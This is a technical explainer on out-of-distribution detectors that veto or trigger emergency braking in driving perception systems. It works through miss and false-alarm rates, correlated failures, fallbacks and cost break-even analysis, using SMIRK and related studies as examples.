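# Out-of-distribution detectors that override a perception model: false alarms against missed hazards

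## The primary model, the detector and the two kinds of error

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Engineers pair these detectors with perception models, the neural networks that find pedestrians, vehicles and signs in sensor data, because those networks can make serious errors on unfamiliar input with high confidence. When a detector can also overrule the perception model, its own errors can change what the system does.

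A car is driving on a country road when its radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision. The camera's perception model reports a pedestrian, and a second component then scores the same image as unlike anything in the training data. Should the car brake?

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator, does not brake when its perception model reports a pedestrian but its detector flags the image as out-of-distribution. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the model may have mistaken a traffic cone or an animal for a person, and that braking hard for nothing can be fatal, with no chance for the driver to counteract it. But the object may also be a person who looks unlike the people in the training images, in which case the car drives on towards them. An override like SMIRK's, which cancels the detection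 so that no action follows, is a *veto*. A designer who worried more about missing a person could instead use an *alarm*, in which a flag triggers the safe action, here braking, even if the perception model reports nothing.

### What the primary model reports

The *primary model* is the perception model whose output the system acts on unless something overrides it. For a camera model like SMIRK's, the output is a list of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Computer-vision papers call such a model an object detector, which is easy to confuse with the OOD detector that monitors it.

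Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that these models usually produce about a thousand candidate boxes per image and discard every one whose confidence falls below a cut-off. The list contains the boxes that remain. Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's cut-off at 0.448, which held the model to about one false detection per thousand images on their validation data.

The set of classes is closed, so the model either labels an object from outside it as some known class or omits the object because all its candidate boxes fall below the cut-off. Omissions are common. Montoya and colleagues ran a model trained on driving scenes over a standard test set of unfamiliar objects, and it reported nothing in 59% of the images. An OOD detector that scores only the reported boxes can't flag anything in those images.

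Confidence is a weak guard against the wrong label. A classifier computes a raw score f for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these". Its exponential also exaggerates gaps between raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, while scores of 20 and 10 give it 99.995%.

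Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled up indefinitely. ReLUs are units that pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region. There the class scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, which drives the confidence towards 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region, a condition that trained networks hardly ever violate. It does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and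 cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

The effect is milder on real inputs but easy to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. Its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a current type of model labeling a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96.

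### From an input to a score and a flag

An OOD detector reduces an input to one number. The method that needs the least computation reuses the primary model's confidence and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar input. This can work despite the 91% figure, because unfamiliar inputs only need to score lower than familiar ones, even if both score high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they mostly do, with a correctly classified digit getting a higher confidence than a noise image in 90% of random pairings.

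SMIRK's detector examines the image without using the primary model. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Borg and colleagues gave it a middle layer of 1,024 numbers, a compression of almost 97%, and trained it only on images from the training set. Because the middle layer is so small, the network learns a compression that suits those images and reconstructs other kinds badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the input and output pixels. The detector flags any image that scores above 0.004.

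A detector can also read the primary model's inner layers, which describe each box by a long vector of numbers called features. Lee and colleagues run the model over its training images and record the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, together with the spread Σ of the features around those averages. A new box with features z then gets its distance to the nearest class:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

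This is the (squared) Mahalanobis distance. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which familiar objects vary a lot. Because a tiny or cropped box gives odd features whatever it contains, Lee and colleagues compare each distance only with those of familiar boxes that are similar in size and are likewise at the image border or away from it. Only about 0.2% of the familiar boxes had a distance as large as the giraffe's, compared with 92% for a real horse.

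With any of these scores, the detector flags an input that scores as strange enough to pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 90% for digits and noise is an AUROC, and Lee and colleagues reach 91.5% to 97.5% on the standard benchmark of unknown objects.

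AUROC sums up all thresholds, while a car runs at one. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, used the confidence score to separate photographs of ten familiar classes from a more varied set, and got an AUROC of 85.7%. That sounds respectable. Yet at the threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar photographs, the detector flagged only 28% of the others. (The task was hard, since some of the "unfamiliar" photographs showed animals and vehicles of kinds the model knew.)

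AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones will flag 95 unfamiliar images and 4,995 familiar ones out of 100,000. When the detector scores boxes, the calculation also leaves out objects that got no box, which Montoya and colleagues mainly criticize about the figures in current use.

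### Errors at three levels

The meaning of "false positive" varies in this literature, even when the term describes only the detector. Henriksson and colleagues treat unfamiliar input as the positive class, so the 72% of unfamiliar photographs that their detector accepted are false negatives. FPR95, a popular benchmark metric, treats familiar input as positive. It is the false positive rate at the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, and under that convention the same photographs are false positives.

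The confusion gets worse when a primary model and a vehicle are also involved, because each has false positives too. Using separate names for the detector's errors and the whole system's errors removes most of this confusion.

| Level | Often called "false positive" | Often called "false negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model | It reports an object that is not there | It fails to report an object that is there |
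| OOD detector | **Needless flag**: it flags an input on which the primary model was right | **Missed error**: it accepts an input on which the primary model was wrong |
| Whole system | **False alarm**: it acts although no hazard is present, for example by braking for nothing | **Miss**: it takes no action although a hazard is present |

The names in the middle row depend on whether the primary model was correct, not on whether the input was familiar. If the detector flags a foggy image that the model read correctly, that is a needless flag, even though it improves the detector's AUROC in a test that counts fog as unfamiliar.

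A component's error does not always make the whole system err. Borg and colleagues count a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. In one of their test images, the predicted box around a real pedestrian is much too large and the overlap is 0.4, so it counts as a false positive for the primary model. If the pedestrian had been on a collision course, the car would still have braked, as it should. The effect of a detector's error also depends on the type of override. A needless flag can cause a missed hazard if the override vetoes the primary model's detection, or a false alarm if the override raises an alarm.

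### Changed appearance, new content and the design domain

An image can be unfamiliar because familiar things look different or because it contains something new. Researchers call the first *covariate shift*, and the usual examples are fog, darkness and sensor noise. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it formally as a change in the distribution of inputs p(x) while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays the same. The second is *semantic shift*, the appearance of a class that was not in the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, using a bicycle that the system has no concept of as an example of semantic shift and familiar road users at night as an example of covariate shift. Usage varies,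 and Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call new classes "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in odd forms, such as an overturned truck.

The two cases call for different responses. When an object belongs to no known class, the model cannot classify it correctly, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery that depends on a better guess. When fog obscures an object of a known class, the model may still classify it correctly, and if it doesn't, a backup sensor or image clean-up may help.

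Detectors are poor at telling the two apart. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily flag familiar classes in a new style. A fog test by Henriksson and colleagues shows how such flagging can be scored as success. They trained a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic relative of SMIRK's detector, on simulated motorway scenes in sunshine, then added fog to other scenes of the same kind. The detector separated foggy from clear images perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. The test didn't include a primary model, so it couldn't show whether one would still have interpreted the foggy road correctly.

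Unfamiliar input also differs from input outside the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the system's makers specify that it should work. SMIRK's ODD is narrow: clear daytime weather, a rural single-lane road, at most 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The training distribution, by contrast, depends on which data somebody collected. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign model for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, but the model may also never learn a rare European sign that lies inside it and has only a handful of training images. With poorly chosen training settings, the model can fail to learn even a sign with plenty of images.

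SMIRK's operational design domain includes children, but its training images contain none. Borg and colleagues trained it on three adult figures from the simulator's catalogue and kept the child and the construction worker for the final tests. A detector that correctly identifies out-of-distribution inputs could therefore flag the child.

### Where the idea comes from

Dependability engineers were adding safety monitors to machines well before neural networks became the standard method for perception. A traditional safety monitor is a simple component that checks whether the system is violating a safety property and, if so, triggers a correction. Ferreira and colleagues list "safety kernel" and "safety bag" among its many names, and note that such monitors often assumed the system perceived its surroundings correctly and checked only its decisions. An OOD detector that can override the primary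 model is also a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the primary model during operation and can change what the system does.

The reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure, comes from machine learning. The term "out-of-distribution detection" came later, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts out-of-distribution detection in one framework with the related problems of anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition.

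Automotive researchers combined the two traditions in the "safety cage", a term that Henriksson and colleagues trace to papers from 2011 and 2016. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes industry workshops where participants discussed a cage that checks every input for novelty and, if the risk looks too high, switches control to a "safe track" that uses no machine learning. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) presents the cage as a reject option for the network. It also argues that work under SOTIF, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, should lead to a requirement for such a cage.

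The safe track is an example of a *fallback*, which is what the system does after it rejects the primary model's output. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) mention others in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*: a human operator, a less capable but safe system, or a fail-safe mode. SMIRK's cage has no safe track. When it rejects a detection, the fallback is not to brake, which leaves the driver to avoid any collision.

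## How a veto and an alarm change misses and false alarms

A flag affects safety only when it changes what the system does. A veto cancels the primary model's hazard report, so it has an effect only when there is one. An alarm has an effect only when the model has reported no hazard, because otherwise the system is already acting. The error rates of both designs follow from this difference.

### The error rates

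An *encounter* is an occasion on which the system must decide whether to act, such as a bend where someone may be standing in the road. The primary model *fires* (reports a hazard) with probability t when a hazard is present and f when none is. Without an override, the system misses a fraction 1 − t of hazards and gives a false alarm in a fraction f of hazard-free encounters.

For a veto, let a be the probability of a flag given that the model fired and a hazard was present, and b the probability of a flag given that it fired and none was. The system misses a hazard if the model was silent or if a flag cancelled a correct detection. It gives a false alarm if the model fired wrongly and the detector accepted the input:

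misses = (1 − t) + ta

false alarms = f(1 − b)

For an alarm, let c and d be the probabilities of a flag given that the model was silent, with and without a hazard. A miss now requires silence from both components, while either one can cause a false alarm:

misses = (1 − t)(1 − c)

false alarms = f + (1 − f)d

The term ta can't be negative, so a veto can never reduce misses. The term (1 − f)d can't be negative either, so an alarm can never reduce false alarms. This holds however good the detector is. With a perfect detector, a veto removes every false alarm but leaves the model's misses unchanged. A veto is therefore the wrong kind of override for a primary model whose problem is overlooking pedestrians.

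Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, reach the same result for an alarm using fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the component errors that could cause it. Reliability engineers call this arrangement a one-out-of-two system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either a software system of about 100,000 lines or a much simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor. They note that this design makes failures to act less likely but may add needless shutdowns.

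### An example with 10,000 encounters

Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters involve a hazard. The model detects 95% of hazards (t = 0.95) and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other encounters (f = 0.02). All the rates in this example are invented. Without the detector, the model misses 5 hazards and gives 198 false alarms.

Adding a veto with a = 0.05 and b = 0.80 cancels 4.75 of the 95 correct detections, so misses rise from 5 to 9.75. It also cancels 80% of the 198 false detections, leaving about 40. The veto removes about 33 false alarms for every miss it adds.

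An alarm with c = 0.40 and d = 0.03 reduces the model's misses from 5 to 3. It also flags 3% of the 9,702 encounters in which the model correctly reported no hazard, which raises false alarms from 198 to about 489. That is about 146 more false alarms for each miss avoided. Whether the veto or the alarm is worth using depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

The four flag rates apply to groups of very different sizes:

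| Flag rate | Group it applies to | Encounters in the group | Effect of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hazards the model reported | 95 | 0.95 more misses |
| b | False detections by the model | 198 | 2 fewer false alarms |
| c | Hazards the model missed | 5 | 0.05 fewer misses |
| d | Correct silences | 9,702 | 97 more false alarms |

An alarm is therefore very sensitive to d. If d were 0.01, the alarm would add 97 false alarms instead of 291.

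### Why each rate depends on the model

Suppose a tester leaves out the primary model and runs the same detector over all 10,000 encounters. It flags 6.75% of the hazards and 4.5% of everything else. These rates are accurate, but they make the detector look nearly worthless. Putting them into the formulas gives 189 remaining false alarms with the veto and 4.7 remaining misses with the alarm. The actual numbers are 40 and 3. The detector does better because its flags are concentrated where the model is wrong, which overall flag rates can't show. For a detector whose flags were concentrated where the model is right, overall rates would overstate the benefit.

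Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, treat the general case of a "primary" component that does the work and a "checker" that looks for its errors. The checker's *coverage* is the share of the primary's failures that it catches. Here, b is the coverage for false detections and c is the coverage for missed hazards. Popov and Strigini point out that coverage has a defined value only for a specified primary, because the primary determines which errors reach the checker. Their model leaves out flags on correct outputs, so a and d must be measured separately.

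The rate c is the hardest to measure. In the example, it is estimated from 5 encounters. If the detector flags 2 of them, a 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 5% to 85%. A tester would need about 2,000 hazards to collect 100 missed ones at t = 0.95, and about 10,000 at t = 0.99.

### When both components fail on the same inputs

Littlewood and Rushby explain that multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the model and the detector usually underestimates how often both fail, even when separate teams built them. This is because some inputs are harder than others. If the model has failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the detector is more likely to fail too. Two components that each fail once in a thousand demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

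Popov and Strigini put this into a formula. Let θ(x) be the probability that the primary fails on input x, and C(x) the probability that the checker catches a failure there. Averaging over the inputs that occur in operation gives

undetected failures = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − cov(θ, C)

The first part is the simple product. The covariance corrects it, and is negative if the checker does worst where the primary fails most.

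Suppose half of all hazards occur in daylight, where the model misses 1% of them and the detector catches 90% of those misses. The other half occur at dusk, where the model misses 9% and the detector catches 30% of those misses. Averaged over the two conditions, the model misses 5% and the detector catches 60%, so the simple product predicts that 2% of hazards get past both. The true figure is 3.2%, because most of the model's misses happen at dusk, where the detector catches fewer of them. The detector's coverage, the share of all the model's misses that it catches, is therefore 36% instead of 60%. Popov and Strigini warn against measuring coverage under each condition and weighting the results by how common the condition is, because the weights should be the number of failures under each condition. They add that the sign of the covariance is in general unknown, so the simple product isn't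 a safe upper or lower bound.

Correlated failure always makes an override less effective at reducing the error it is meant to reduce, because that error remains only when both the model and the detector fail. Suppose that, in the 10,000 encounters, the detector accepts most of the hazards that the model misses, so that c is 0.10 instead of 0.40. The alarm then leaves 4.5 misses, so it prevents only half a miss while adding 291 false alarms. Similarly, if b falls from 0.80 to 0.20 because the detector accepts most of the images that cause the model's false alarms, the veto leaves 158 false alarms and still adds 4.75 misses.

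Yuhas and Easwaran's risk formulas assume that the two components' results are independent when both finish in time. They justify this assumption by training the detector separately. Separate training prevents the detector from inheriting the model's weights, but both components can still fail on the same difficult input, such as a dim, distant figure.

The two components may also share a sensor. If a parked van hides a child from the camera, neither component has anything unusual to react to. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of undetected failures in a monitored system by M + F × P, where M is the rate of failures in shared mechanisms such as sensors, F is the failure rate of the main component and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Improving the monitor does not reduce M. They derive the product F × P, which resembles the shortcut they warn against, for a monitor so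 simple that its builders can plausibly claim it will never miss a failure. An OOD detector with known missed errors is certainly imperfect, so P equals 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without a detector. The detector's builders therefore have to measure how the model and detector perform together.

The overlap is easiest to see in detectors that reuse the model's own confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows that such a score cannot detect a small change in an image's features that leaves the confidence unchanged. If the model makes an error with high confidence, the detector accepts it. A detector that uses only the input avoids this dependence, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it also lacks information about where the model is weak. Two networks trained on the same data can learn different features, so an autoencoder may flag images that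 the model handles correctly, which raises a and d.

### When the primary model improves

Retraining can improve a perception model yet make the system less safe under the same monitor, though developers, who retrain often, tend to assume that a better model makes a safer system. Suppose the model misses 5 hazards and the alarm catches 2 of them, so the system misses 3. Retraining fixes those 2 but introduces a new miss that the detector does not flag. The model's misses fall from 5 to 4, but the system's rise from 3 to 4. Popov and Strigini conclude that an improvement to the primary is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures without creating any new ones.

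Retraining rarely offers that guarantee. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and was retrained on cases where it had failed. The retrained network failed much less often, but it did worse than before in some situations, and it failed on another runway because of effects missing from the added data.

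Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for the problem in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network that drives a car, each from a different stage of its training, and tested every version in 2,400 scenarios. Their monitor was a conventional program that used lidar (laser ranging) to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. It works as an alarm, although it isn't an OOD detector. They recorded every trip, then replayed those that ended in a crash, this time letting the monitor brake during the last two seconds.

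In normal traffic without the monitor, the second version of the network crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. Between these versions, the share of crashes that the unchanged monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. With the monitor active, the second version crashed 0.120 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.125 times, so the improvement disappeared. When there were twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. An assessor who measured the share of prevented crashes on the second version and reused it for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over the traffic conditions.

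These cars drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists but don't estimate how common it is. Training also made the monitored car much safer in normal traffic between the first version and the fifth. But a safety argument can't assume that coverage stays constant.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that seems to point the other way, but it measures something different. The study trained four image classifiers and, at regular stages of training, tested three detectors that use the classifiers' outputs. As the classifiers became more accurate, the detectors got better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, almost linearly. This result counts unfamiliar images caught, while b and c count the model's remaining errors caught.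 A better classifier can be less confident about unfamiliar images in general and still make its few remaining errors with high confidence.

The problem can get worse if the model keeps learning after deployment. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) paired such a classifier with a monitor that raises an alarm once enough prediction errors have accumulated. After a sudden change in the data, the classifier often recovered before there were enough errors to trigger the alarm. At one threshold, the monitor missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points and 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. It missed more of the larger changes because the classifier adapted to them faster.

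Even if b and c stay constant, an override helps less as the model improves, and may stop being worth having. A veto can lower the false-alarm rate by at most f, so it helps less as f falls, while the rate of misses it adds, ta, stays about the same. If f in the example fell from 0.02 to 0.001, the veto would remove about 8 false alarms and still add 4.75 misses. Similarly, an alarm prevents fewer misses as t approaches 1, but the false alarms it adds remain.

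### What the fallback does to the two errors

A veto and an alarm are the two simplest fallbacks: after a flag, the system never acts or always acts. Other fallbacks act on some flagged encounters and leave others alone. Let r be the probability that the fallback acts when a flagged encounter involves a hazard, and s the probability that it acts when one doesn't. Then

misses = (1 − t)(1 − c) + [ta + (1 − t)c](1 − r)

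false alarms = f(1 − b) + [fb + (1 − f)d]s

The terms in square brackets cover the flagged encounters, which the system leaves to the fallback. Setting r and s to 0 gives the formulas for a veto, and setting both to 1 gives those for an alarm.

In the example, the detector flags 6.75 hazards and about 449 other encounters. Here is what happens to them under different fallbacks:

| Response to a flag | r | s | Misses | False alarms |
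|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (primary model alone) | – | – | 5 | 198 |
| Never act (veto) | 0 | 0 | 9.75 | 40 |
| Always act (alarm) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 489 |
| Use a good second sensor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 62 |
| Hand over to an inattentive driver | 0.50 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 44 |

The second sensor reduces both errors, which neither a veto nor an alarm can do, because it adds information. It only has to beat the primary model on the flagged encounters. The model fired on 4.75 of the 6.75 flagged hazards, or 70%, so any fallback with r above 70% reduces misses. The model also fired on 158 of the 449 other flagged encounters, or 35%, so any fallback with s below 35% reduces false alarms. But r and s also have to be measured on flagged inputs, because a backup camera that performs well on a clear day may do much worse in the fog that caused the flag.

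Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that switch to a backup sensor, use a higher-resolution sensor on the doubtful area or consult other models. Some systems instead repair the image, for example by removing haze or water drops, and run the primary model again. A clearer image helps little when the object itself is unfamiliar, but a broader label may be enough. If the system can't distinguish a car from a truck, "vehicle" may be specific enough to decide whether to brake.

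In a *simplex architecture*, a monitor switches from a high-performance neural controller to a simple one that engineers trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a test in which a strong push drove a neural controller towards instability, and the safe controller took over and brought the system back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network, so that one flag doesn't leave the system on the simple controller permanently. Ferreira and colleagues think the idea would be valuable for perception but hard to apply, since few simple controllers can work without a neural network to interpret the scene. A laser that stops the car for every object would miss little, but it can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and its s would be so high that the car would hardly be usable.

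Handing over to the driver produces few false alarms, because a driver who looks up and sees an empty road won't brake. The effect on misses depends on how quickly the driver can respond. A driver who is already steering, as in a car with SMIRK, may have seen the pedestrian before the system did, while one who has been reading has to look up, understand the scene and brake, perhaps within four seconds. Ferreira and colleagues consider a handover hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction.

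*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) names restricted operation as a possible response to a warning, which for a car could mean a lower speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 70 to 50 km/h roughly halves it. Slowing down also gives the primary model more time to find a hazard, if there is one, and makes a late reaction less harmful. A needless flag then causes a mild slowdown instead of an emergency stop, so a designer can tolerate a higher d. The flag must come early, because slowing gently helps little when a car is already seconds from a collision.

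Sometimes no fallback is safe. Littlewood and Rushby observe that shutting off a faulty component only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which can also be dangerous unless a larger system compensates. An airliner has other engines and sources of air data, but a car on a motorway whose driver is asleep may have nothing comparable, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking might not be safe there. Terrosi and colleagues mention that in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, cars that brake hard are frequently hit from behind, although their own simulation excluded such crashes. If one in a hundred of the 291 extra stops in the example caused a rear-end collision, the alarm would cause about three collisions while preventing two misses. A designer can exclude such roads or weather from the operational design domain, but this lowers availability, the share of time in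 which the system can do its job without its monitor stopping it.

### Using a veto and an alarm together

Each override reduces a different error, but combining them with a single detector and a single threshold can increase both. The combination reverses the model's decision at every flag, cancelling the detection if the model made one and braking if it did not. In the example, this gives 7.75 misses and 331 false alarms, more of each than the primary model alone. Both increase because most flags fall on encounters that the model got right, even though the detector flags a larger share of the model's errors than of its correct decisions.

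The combination can work if each override applies only in the conditions that suit it. Ferreira and colleagues cite research that found an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles, and they suggest building monitors for those situations. Suppose the alarm in the example may brake only when radar also detects an object in the car's path, and that this is true of 4 of the 5 missed hazards but only 500 of the 9,702 correct silences. If c and d are the same in this smaller group, the alarm leaves 3.4 misses and 213 false alarms. This restriction keeps most of the alarm's benefit and removes nearly all of the false alarms it added. The designer could reserve the veto for conditions in which hard braking is especially dangerous and a second sensor detects nothing in the road.

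Such conditions can also disable a monitor when it is needed. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, because the computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning logic blocked the warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false warnings. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended changing the logic so that the separate unit could always trigger the warning.

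## Weighing a missed hazard against a false alarm

In the 10,000-encounter example, the veto removes about 33 false alarms for every miss it adds, and the alarm adds about 146 false alarms for every miss it prevents. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a miss, M, compares with the harm from a false alarm, F, measured in the same unit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the primary model has reported a pedestrian and the detector has scored the image. Let p be the probability that a hazard is really there, given both the report and the score. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it may be a false alarm. Cancelling the detection has an expected cost of pM, because it may be a miss. The veto is cheaper if pM < (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

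veto if p < F / (F + M)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 25%, even if the detection is probably false.

For an alarm, let q be the probability of a hazard given that the model was silent and given the detector's score. Doing nothing costs qM on average and braking costs (1 − q)F, so

alarm if q > F / (F + M)

The same limit applies to both overrides, but they start from very different probabilities. In the example, 95 of the model's 293 reports are real hazards, or 32%. In the 9,707 cases where the model reports nothing, there are only 5 hazards, or 0.05%. If M is three times F, a flag would have to raise that 0.05% almost 500-fold before braking made sense.

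Both formulas assume that correct decisions do no harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, in which M is the harm that braking avoids when a hazard is present and F is the harm it adds when there is none. If braking would only slow the car from 50 to 30 km/h before it hits someone, M is the harm of a collision at 50 km/h minus the harm of one at 30 km/h. Elkan warns that people easily measure different costs from different baselines. For example, a published cost table for bank loans assigned 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

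### Pricing the example

The veto in the example cancels about 163 detections, of which 4.75 are real hazards, so p is 2.9%, far below 25%. The veto is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. The alarm triggers braking in about 293 encounters where the primary model detected nothing, and 2 of them involve a hazard, so q is 0.7%. The alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 146 times as bad as a false alarm. Between 33 and 146, neither override is worthwhile, and the designer should use the primary model's output unchanged.

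The total cost of each design, in units of F, is the number of misses times M/F plus the number of false alarms:

| Cost of a miss | Primary model alone | Veto | Alarm | Good second sensor as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false alarms | 213 | 69 | 498 | 73 |
| 20 false alarms | 298 | 235 | 549 | 136 |
| 100 false alarms | 698 | 1,015 | 789 | 430 |
| 300 false alarms | 1,698 | 2,965 | 1,389 | 1,165 |

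Leaving aside its price, the second sensor is the cheapest option whenever a miss costs between about 4 and 630 false alarms.

Nobody knows M/F exactly, but a designer only has to know whether it is above or below a break-even figure. *Cost Curves* (2006) discusses the same point for comparisons between any two classifiers. If every plausible estimate lies between 200 and 2,000, the alarm beats both the veto and the unaided model, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that.

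The figures of 33 and 146 are averages over everything the detector flags, so a designer can't use them to set the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the share of correct detections that the veto cancels (a) from 0.05 to 0.06, and the share of false detections it cancels (b) from 0.80 to 0.81. This would remove about 2 false alarms and add 0.95 misses. Real hazards would make up 32% of the newly cancelled detections, which is over the 25% limit, so with M at three times F the designer should keep the old threshold, even though the veto as a whole would still look worthwhile.

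### When hazards become rarer or more common

Let h be the share of encounters that involve a hazard. In the notation of the error-rate formulas, the break-even values of M/F are

veto: [(1 − h)/h] × fb/(ta)

alarm: [(1 − h)/h] × (1 − f)d/[(1 − t)c]

If the detection and flag rates stay the same, both figures rise slightly more than tenfold when hazards become ten times rarer:

| Encounters with a hazard | Veto pays if a miss costs less than | Alarm pays if a miss costs more than |
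|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 false alarms | 13 false alarms |
| 1 in 100 | 33 false alarms | 146 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 337 false alarms | 1,469 false alarms |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the same detector should trigger braking outside a school at closing time, where 1 encounter in 10 might involve a hazard, and veto braking on a road where 1 in 100 does. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain that frequency and harm affect the best decision only through the ratio of hazard frequency times the harm of a miss to non-hazard frequency times the harm of a false alarm. Rarer hazards therefore have the same effect as less harmful misses.

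This misleads anyone who estimates p on test data, because pedestrians are usually far more common in test sets than on roads. If half the test encounters involve a hazard, 75% of the detections cancelled by the example's veto are real. A designer who relied on that figure would reject the veto, but on the road the share is only 2.9%. Test data makes the alarm, by contrast, look better than it is, since q is 40% in the test set and 0.7% on the road. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hazard are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 99 on the road, so the designer converts the test-set value of p or q to odds and divides by 99. The correction assumes that hazards look the same in both places and differ only in how common they are.

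### Capping one error

A safety team can avoid choosing M and F by putting a limit on one error and making the other as low as possible. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after a 1933 lemma that Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply to classifiers that may decline to answer. For a veto, the team might allow the detector to cancel at most 5% of correct detections. It then ranks scores by the ratio

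(how common the score is among false detections) / (how common it is among correct ones)

and cancels detections from the highest ratio down until it reaches the 5% limit. The lemma guarantees that no other rule based on the same score removes more false alarms within that limit.

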